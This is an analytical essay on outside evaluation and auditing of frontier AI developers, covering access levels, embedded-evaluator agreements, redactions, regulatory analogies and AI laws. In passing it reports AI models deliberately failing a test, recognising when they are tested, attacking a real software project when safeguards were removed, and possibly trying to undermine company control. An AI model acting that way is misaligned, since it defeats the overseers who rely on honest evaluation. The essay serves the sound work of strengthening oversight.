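Even an independent evaluator can check only what the developer lets it see, and readers learn only what the evaluator may publish. A contract between the developer and the evaluator usually sets both limits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside evaluators often had limited access to a model, little information about it and only days to test it. By that autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

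### Levels of access

The table runs from the least access to the most.

| Access | What an outsider can check | Main risk or cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What customers can get the model to do | Almost none |
| Early access | Whether the model has obvious dangerous abilities before release | A later release, or leaks about an unreleased model |
| Model without safeguards | Whether refusals hide a dangerous ability | Theft or misuse of a model that refuses nothing |
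| Visible reasoning | Whether a low score reflects inability or a deliberate failure | Rivals could use the reasoning to copy the model |
| Internal records and staff | Whether claims about training and internal tests are accurate | Exposure of trade secrets, and staff time |
| Presence inside the company | Whether staff follow the company's own safety procedures | The widest exposure, and the most staff time |

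An outsider who tests only the public product needs almost nothing from the developer. But safeguards can hide what the model can do, and query limits may leave too few results for a firm conclusion. Any dangerous ability the evaluator finds is also already available to the public.

Early access solves the timing problem only if it lasts long enough. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. During a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one the evaluator tested. Repeating a few of the tests on the final version would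 show whether the changes mattered.

Evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards, because a refusal can hide an ability, but that is also the version a criminal would most like to have. Even a well-meaning evaluator can cause harm with it. When the AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards and left internet access on, the model attacked a real software project.

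Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a deliberate failure, like o3's on the chemistry test. Evaluators can learn more from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a dangerous one-word answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but one who can read the probabilities will find it on the first attempt. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of the model's design, such as its size.

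White-box access, the deepest access to the model itself, lets evaluators examine and change its internal workings. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried this on a model that its developer keeps private. But OpenAI's recent agreement with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, covers analysis of model internals.

Testing can't confirm most claims about how a developer trained a model. METR learned that Anthropic's claim about training pressure was wrong after METR asked for details and Anthropic found the error in its own records. Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including the rewards the model received and how the developer responded to warning signs. A simpler option is for the developer to give a formal yes-or-no answer. OpenAI once attested that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. That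 took little time and exposed few secrets, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it.

Some risks depend on the company's behaviour as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Someone inside the company can check whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

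Nobody has published a good estimate of the staff time this takes. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic involved about fifteen interviews, which probably took Anthropic's staff a few dozen hours at most. Setting up secure access and checking the report for secrets may well have taken longer. Charnock and colleagues point out that the employees who know how to do this may be too busy, and suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

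### The risk of leaks

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the security risks of each kind of access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute. The table shows some of their ratings, with a dash where they gave none.

| Kind of access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
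|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | High | – | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | Low | Medium | High |
| Internal test results | – | Medium | Low | High |

Even letting someone ask a model questions carries a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train a copy on the answers. But paying customers can do the same, so giving an evaluator this access adds little risk once the model is on sale. Internal test results are more awkward to share. An evaluator needs them to check the developer's conclusions, but a leak could reveal to attackers which weaknesses the developer already knows about.

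The ratings come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues describe them as indicative. They estimate how much a kind of access could contribute to an attack, not how often attacks happen. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The report nevertheless opposes blanket restrictions and recommends matching protection to the risk, for example with accounts that expire automatically.

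Few of the real incidents in the RUSI report involved evaluators. In the closest example, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the whole model soon appeared on a file-sharing network. Evaluators who use a model on the developer's servers never have a copy, so they couldn't leak it in the same way.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A breach could do more damage now that METR works inside more than one developer. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators could unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another.

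Both reports label three levels of access AL1 to AL3, but they define the levels differently. Charnock and colleagues include a model's raw reasoning and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to it) in AL1, the lowest level, while Hurel and colleagues put both in AL2. A developer could therefore promise AL1 access and then withhold the reasoning that an evaluator expected to read. Contracts would be safer if they listed each item the evaluator may see.

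### The agreements of autumn 2026

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's with Apollo Research.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company equipment and workspace | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo Research publishes two reports |
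| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can ask for it, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised the lack of a veto, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) gave more weight to the power to redact. The two are compatible, but a broad enough redaction right could leave little in the report that METR is free to publish. METR's listed right to comment on redactions comes from its November assessment. That assessment began in August, before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, so the terms for later work may differ.

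OpenAI's other agreements are also limited to particular subjects, and OpenAI can ask its evaluators to delay publication. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine samples of the model's training records. Choosing the largest run is sensible because it probably produces one of the most capable models, and because size is harder to manipulate than a vague standard such as "most relevant". But METR could miss a problem that arises only in a smaller run.

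Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make their models safer, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it gives the public less of an independent check than METR's or Apollo Research's reports should.

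Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced it to sign these agreements. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same access as employees, and Mowshowitz objected that these terms don't do so. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. Mowshowitz found this plausible but considered Altman's pledge much stronger, and hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access. Some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

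Limited access matters most when an evaluator doesn't know what to ask for. While gathering records for METR, Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident in transcripts that its own search had missed. An evaluator limited to a fixed list of records would probably not have known those transcripts existed. But limited access has advantages for a first attempt, since the company exposes less and the evaluator is less likely to spend four months finding its way around.

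### What employees tell evaluators

Under Apollo Research's agreement, when an OpenAI employee says something important in conversation, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong about work outside their own team. A formal attestation also commits the company to a statement it would be embarrassed to retract. But the rule gives OpenAI control over whether the report includes anything that only its employees know. If an engineer says that managers ignored a warning and no document records it, OpenAI can keep that account out.

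OpenAI's refusal to attest to a statement is evidence that the statement is false, but the strength of that evidence depends on how readily OpenAI attests to unwelcome facts. Suppose half of the worrying things employees say are true, and OpenAI never attests to a false one. If it attests to 80% of the true ones, a statement it refuses to attest to has a 17% chance of being true. If it attests to only 20% of them, the chance is 44%. Readers could estimate this chance better if Apollo Research published how many attestations it had requested and received.

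The rule could also make employees less candid. To request an attestation, an evaluator has to tell the company what it has heard, and if only three people work on the subject, managers can easily guess who said it. An employee who fears dismissal may withhold information without the evaluator ever knowing.

Contracts could reduce this fear by stating that employees may answer any question within the evaluation's scope without breaching their duty of confidentiality. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements against staff who raise safety concerns helps, but it covers criticism of the company, not disclosure of its secrets. Evaluators could also interview everyone in a small team, so that being interviewed doesn't single anyone out.

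### METR's redacted assessment

METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is the hardest test of these arrangements so far. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. This is plausible, because METR had seen how much computing power Anthropic used for different kinds of training, how its internal models scored and what it expected of a future model. A rival could use the computing figures to decide how to allocate its own computing power. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, helping rivals catch up would make matters worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders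 can't tell which motive was behind any particular redaction.

METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the report together describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, so readers can identify which conclusions rest on evidence they can't see. Some descriptions are vague because METR found it hard to explain those redactions without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

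Readers can still check part of METR's estimate of the current speed. Its final figure of about 2 was close to the 1.9 it got from the public index of test scores. The hidden evidence as a whole probably didn't clearly support a much higher or lower figure, or METR's final estimate would have been further from 1.9. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz instead took the report to imply that METR had a stronger case than it could publish.

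It is much harder to check whether the acceleration will continue. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers mostly have to trust METR on this question.

The right to publish a conclusion matters more than the right to publish any single piece of evidence. Suppose an evaluator sees six worrying pieces of evidence and four reassuring ones, and the company removes all six worrying ones. A reader who saw only the other four would think there was no problem, unless they also had the evaluator's verdict, based on all ten, and so knew that the missing evidence was worse than the rest. METR concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, so the redactions didn't suppress every unwelcome finding. METR could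 help readers further by stating how many of the redacted items were worrying and how many were reassuring.

A second evaluator could also read the unredacted report. Suppose an evaluator says a system has crossed a threshold in 80% of cases where it has and 20% of cases where it hasn't. One such verdict raises a reader's belief from 50% to 80%, and a second raises it to 94% if the two evaluators' errors are independent. The gain would be smaller if they shared assumptions. Redactions could also expire, since a training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in two years. Mowshowitz suggested that Congress should obtain the full report now.

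Revisions, like redactions, can hide what an evaluator found. A developer may fix its report after seeing a draft review, and readers then see only the improved version. METR dealt with this in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's automated research section by publishing its reviews of both the original and the revised text. It recommended that people read the first review and listed the differences in an appendix. Publishing both takes almost no extra work and needn't reveal any secrets.

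### Proposed minimum terms

On 18 September 2026, more than 100 people signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, have full editorial control, do no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Companies should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them report disagreements, including disagreements with the company's own staff.
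3. Evaluators should be able to explain their methods and terms, speak freely to the company's board and publish their evidence. Companies may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
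5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do similar work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting the fifth condition. OpenAI's agreements are more limited and do not meet it. Accenture would not meet the first condition because it does other business with Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, which is more than the third condition allows, although protecting intellectual property might have justified many of the same redactions.

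The fourth condition protects evaluators but doesn't mention the employees who talk to them. This is a serious gap because an employee who loses a job may lose most of their income, while an evaluator that loses one contract may have others. Under the third condition, companies would limit non-disclosure agreements, which could help if those limits also covered employees.

Several signatories work for evaluators that would benefit from these terms, including Transluce and METR. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have no obvious stake of that kind. The letter describes its list as incomplete and calls for more detailed standards. It cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations and which some evaluators have begun to use. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 calls for enough technical access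 to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. It also recommends sharing system prompts, internal test results and known weaknesses where they are relevant. Developers and evaluators can still disagree about how much access is enough, but a developer that refuses a specific item on the list at least has to explain why.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate urgent findings. A four-month pilot like Apollo Research's can't provide continuous coverage. An evaluator might finish in March and miss a model that the company starts using internally in April.

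### Whether access produces evidence

An evaluator could spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents and still produce little more than a general impression that the staff are careful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that access to AI companies leads to useful results. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluation role with Anthropic.

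Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around specific safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. This is similar to prespecification in a drug trial, especially if the evaluator and the company agree in advance what would count against each claim. The paper also warns that assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

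Apollo Research will test four claims at OpenAI. One is that models haven't tried to undermine the company's control during internal use. A single clear example would disprove this, but proving it is much harder. If evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen records and find no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by the rule of three. A million such records could then contain up to about 1,000 attempts, or more if the evaluators missed any in their sample.

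Evaluators can improve on this by searching the most suspicious records first, though they then can't use the rule of three to estimate how many attempts remain. They could do both and report the results separately. Readers would need to know how many records the evaluators read, how they chose them and how often they caught attempts planted as a test. A company could rarely claim that this information would help its competitors.

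## Government testing, delegated certification and audits required by law

An embedded evaluator sees only what its contract allows, and the company can decline to renew the contract. Governments can set the terms instead. They can test products themselves, let a company's employees certify its products under supervision, or require companies to hire auditors. Other industries have tried all three, with mixed results.

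### Face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs a long-standing test of face-recognition software. A developer sends in a finished program, and the agency runs it on its own computers with photographs the developer never sees, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. The program must either determine whether two photographs show the same person or find one face among millions. The agency knows who is in each photograph, so a computer can score the answers.

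The agency needs to collect and label the photographs only once. Testing another program then takes little more than computing time, and developers pay nothing. All the programs are tested on the same photographs, so buyers can compare them directly. The agency also limits how often each developer may submit a program, which makes it harder to keep trying versions until one scores well by chance, as companies could on Chatbot Arena. With so many photographs, the agency can measure even rare errors. If a program made no false matches in a million pairs of different people, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 3 in a million for its true error rate.

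Vendors were unlikely to advertise some of the results. For a 2019 report, the agency tested 189 programs on about 18 million photographs. Many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Others showed much smaller differences, which is useful for a buyer to know.

Developers choose whether to take part in the test, and the program they submit may differ from the one they sell. The agency doesn't set a pass mark. A program that does well on visa pictures may do badly on blurred security footage.

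AI evaluators would find this design hard to copy in full. Developers seldom hand over their best models, so outsiders usually test them on the developer's servers, where the developer could read and keep the questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes secure computing environments that could hide the questions from the developer and the model from the evaluator. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only with small systems. Many questions about dangerous abilities also have no answer key, because evaluators won't build a weapon to check whether a model's design for it works. The approach suits hacking exercises better, since a computer can check whether the model broke in.

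### Public institutes that test AI

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's science and technology department. It tests leading models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, often before release, and studies how well safeguards work. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which makes it much larger than METR. But it isn't a regulator. Companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't block a release.

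The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the same agency that tests face recognition. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none.

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Fortune's *Baffling White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes the order's statement that the framework is not a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. In October, the legal publication Lawfare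 described the result as a de facto licensing system.

Companies agreed to the framework in August, but the White House didn't publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling", Fortune reported. Smaller AI companies were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). There may be good security reasons to keep some test questions secret, but if nobody outside knows what the government tests or what would count as failing, the public learns very little from a company's statement that the government has reviewed its model. The face-recognition tests avoid this problem by keeping the photographs secret and publishing the method and the scores.

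Public testers don't earn fees from the companies they test, but they have interests of their own. A government may want its country's AI companies to beat foreign rivals, or may be in a dispute with a company it tests. Publishing the criteria in advance would make it easier to notice if these interests affected a verdict.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Certifying an airliner takes far more engineers than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) employs. For the 737 MAX, the agency let employees on Boeing's payroll check much of the design on its behalf. Boeing's certification unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45. In 2019, the agency's acting head told senators that doing all such work itself would take roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion.

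The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee found in its 2020 final report that Boeing had a strong financial reason to present the MAX as a small change from earlier 737s. The company had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees discussed the risk that describing MCAS as new would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

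The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. Boeing didn't pass on the test result, and neither did employees who knew of it and were supposed to represent the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

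The FAA made serious mistakes of its own. Its managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, the agency estimated that there could be about 15 more over the fleet's lifetime without a software fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The committee was also struck that the MAX had complied with the certification rules. More diligent compliance checks might not have prevented the crashes, because the rules let Boeing assume that pilots would react quickly.

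Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and assign each one an adviser at the agency. Companies may not interfere with these employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change a plane's flight path without the pilot's input, and the FAA can't delegate work on critical new features until it has checked the assumptions behind them.

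An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities to pressure these employees. But managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. AI companies could face a similar problem because the staff who judge a model's risks usually depend on the company for their salaries and shares. If a law made them represent a regulator, it would need to protect their pay and require them to report bad results, and the regulator would need enough experts to understand those reports.

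### Car emissions on the road

European regulators used to measure cars' fuel use and pollution only in a laboratory, where every car followed the same published pattern of speeds. The manufacturer paid the testing firm and could choose which country's authority would approve the car.

The official figures became less realistic over time. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, compared them with records of the fuel drivers used. In 2001, cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and in 2017 they emitted 39% more. With a gap of 39%, a car sold as using 5 litres per 100 kilometres would use about 7. Manufacturers could create much of this gap without breaking the rules, because they knew the test in detail and could prepare a car carefully for it.

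Researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars had software that could detect a laboratory test and change how the engine ran.

From September 2017, the European Union phased in a more realistic laboratory test and added a road test for pollutants. To give manufacturers time to adapt, the rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. New cars also carry meters that record their fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 used about 20% more fuel than their official figures. This gap seems to have roughly halved, though the older estimate came from different data.

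AI evaluators face a similar problem when models recognise tests, even if nobody has programmed them to. The nearest equivalent of a road test is to examine a sample of what models do in ordinary use, as Apollo Research plans to do with OpenAI's internal records. A company can't easily prepare a model for such a check, although it could influence the result if it chose the sample.

### What AI laws and codes require

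Few AI laws require a company to let an outsider test its models, and the strictest wording on the subject is in a voluntary code. The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What it requires of outsiders' involvement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions | None under the code itself; 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
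| California's SB 53 | Disclosure of how far outsiders were involved | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | An independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | None |

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree that, except in two cases, qualified independent evaluators will test a model for each serious risk in addition to the company's own tests.

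The first exception applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The company makes this comparison itself, partly from its own test scores, so a developer that underestimates a new model's abilities may also conclude that it needn't let anyone else check the model. The second applies when the company can't find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A company could make this exception more likely by offering evaluators poor terms. A company that uses either exception must explain to the EU's AI Office why it applies. Since August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to test models itself. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5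 billion.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they use third parties to assess those risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their own assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators would comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, also requires published frameworks, and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither law requires an independent audit.

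### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois was the first US state to require audits of AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations must hire a third party to audit them every year.

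The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe any significant failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must explain its redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

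The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, which includes following the framework it wrote for itself. The company sets its own capability thresholds. If it raises one, it has to publish a justification within 30 days, but the next audit will use the new threshold. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a weak framework. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the law may encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

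The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules are sensible, but weaker in two respects than the ones that failed in Gujarat, where auditors needed official certification and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" but doesn't say who certifies it, and it doesn't limit how long a company can keep the same auditor. It also doesn't provide for rechecks. The law entitles the state's attorney general to see only a redacted report, whereas the FDA receives full results from drug companies.

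The penalties are small. A company that skips its first audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company the law covers. A thorough audit might cost as much. Most large companies will probably comply anyway to avoid a public lawsuit, but the fine alone gives them little reason to pay for a better audit than the law requires.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, companies should have four layers: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees all of this (*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino, 2026).

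The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to aim for the board committee to meet by the end of January. They set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A hiring deadline is easy to check, but a company can easily meet it by signing a contract for a narrow review with a firm it already knows. The accord would be more useful if the companies also published the auditors' names, terms of access and reporting dates.

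### Levels of assurance

"Audited" can describe anything from three weeks of asking a model questions to years of inspections. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so readers can tell the difference. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
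| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems, decision records and staff | Hidden training runs, and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
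| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware and tamper-evident records, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as access to internal data and interviews with staff, but METR didn't test the unreleased models and studied only one kind of risk.

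The levels also address the problem that even a careful audit can mislead readers if its scope is too narrow. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected, while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer safeguards. Readers would then be wrong to treat the finding as a verdict on the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

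Their independence rules go further than Illinois's. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the audit should disclose any they hold. Audit firms should keep consulting separate from auditing, and people should wait before moving between auditors and developers. Audit firms should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Financial auditors often limit each client to 10% or 15% of annual fees, but there are so few leading AI companies that a specialist firm could hardly stay below that limit. A firm with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each.

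At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying, but Illinois's law, passed after their proposal, still lets companies pay their own auditors. Many contributors to the proposal worked for organisations that could do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those organisations would benefit from more demand for their work, though stricter conflict-of-interest rules would also restrict them.

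The industry has described a smaller role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the leading developers, has presented third-party assessment as an addition to a company's own testing, useful for confirming results or supplying missing expertise. In 2025 OpenAI described three kinds of outside work: independent tests, reviews of its methods and trials of its models by specialists. Such work can improve a company's evidence, but the company keeps control of the overall case for safety. Brundage and colleagues instead want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an investigation if they find something worrying.

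### Whether there are enough auditors

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A handful of models exceed the 10²⁶ threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AAL-1 audits of 30 models would cost $9 million to $18 million in total. Auditing 200 would cost at most $120 million, less than the $200 million a year that Anthropic alone expects to invest in building evaluation capacity with Accenture.

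Evaluators are scarcer. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time evaluators eleven weeks, or roughly 0.6 of a working year. At that rate, assessing 30 models for a single risk would take 18 people a full year, and assessing 200 would take 120 people. Covering four risks would take about 72 and 480 people respectively. METR has about 35 employees, and the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve member organisations. Some of the work might be easier to repeat, and AI systems could do part of it, though using a developer's own model to audit that developer would be awkward.

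Illinois avoids much of this problem by requiring one audit per company each year, however many models the company releases. If ten companies qualified and each audit took five people three months, the work would occupy about 12 people full time. But a yearly audit can miss a lot. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. METR's review of the models Anthropic had in July didn't appear until November, when customers were already using newer ones.

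Testing before release has to fit into a few weeks. The EU code treats 20 working days as enough for most evaluations, and the US framework allows up to 30 days. METR had ten working days with Mythos 5.1. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks, an evaluation of 20 working days takes up four of them. That seems manageable if evaluators can prepare their tests in advance, but an AAL-2 audit would barely finish before the next release. Audits that take this long are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release and whether staff feel able to object.

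### Box-ticking and delay

Critics of mandatory audits worry that companies will learn to satisfy auditors without becoming safer. The 737 MAX and the old emissions tests show that this can happen even with a powerful regulator. The risk may be greater for AI, because Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues say that no detailed, widely accepted criteria exist for leading AI systems. Without such criteria, an auditor may fall back on what is easy to verify, such as whether a signed document exists.

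Brundage and colleagues share this worry. They suggest letting auditors change the scope of an audit as they learn more, and creating a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Congress created such a body for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Nobody has tried this for AI, but the Gujarat experiment gives some reason for optimism, since unannounced rechecks were part of a package that made auditors much more accurate. Even a box-ticking audit may do some good if it checks something important. Asking whether the company monitored all its training runs would have revealed the gap at OpenAI.

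The other worry is that audits will delay safety fixes. Suppose criminals have found a way around a model's safeguards and succeed ten times a week. If the company has to wait four weeks for approval of a fix, the criminals will succeed 40 more times. Now suppose the company can install the fix at once and have it reviewed afterwards. If there is a 5% chance that the fix is faulty, and a faulty fix would allow 50 successes a week until the review finds it four weeks later, the expected number of successes is 10. In this case it is better to install the fix before the review.

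Requiring a review first is easier to justify for a new model, because nobody is harmed while its release is delayed and a mistake could be much more serious. A sensible rule would let companies strengthen safeguards immediately and tell the auditor the same day, but require a review before they release a more capable model or weaken a safeguard. Some changes would be hard to classify, since an update can improve one safeguard and damage another. Illinois's law doesn't make a company wait for an audit before changing or releasing a model, so its audits shouldn't delay fixes, but they also can't stop a dangerous release.
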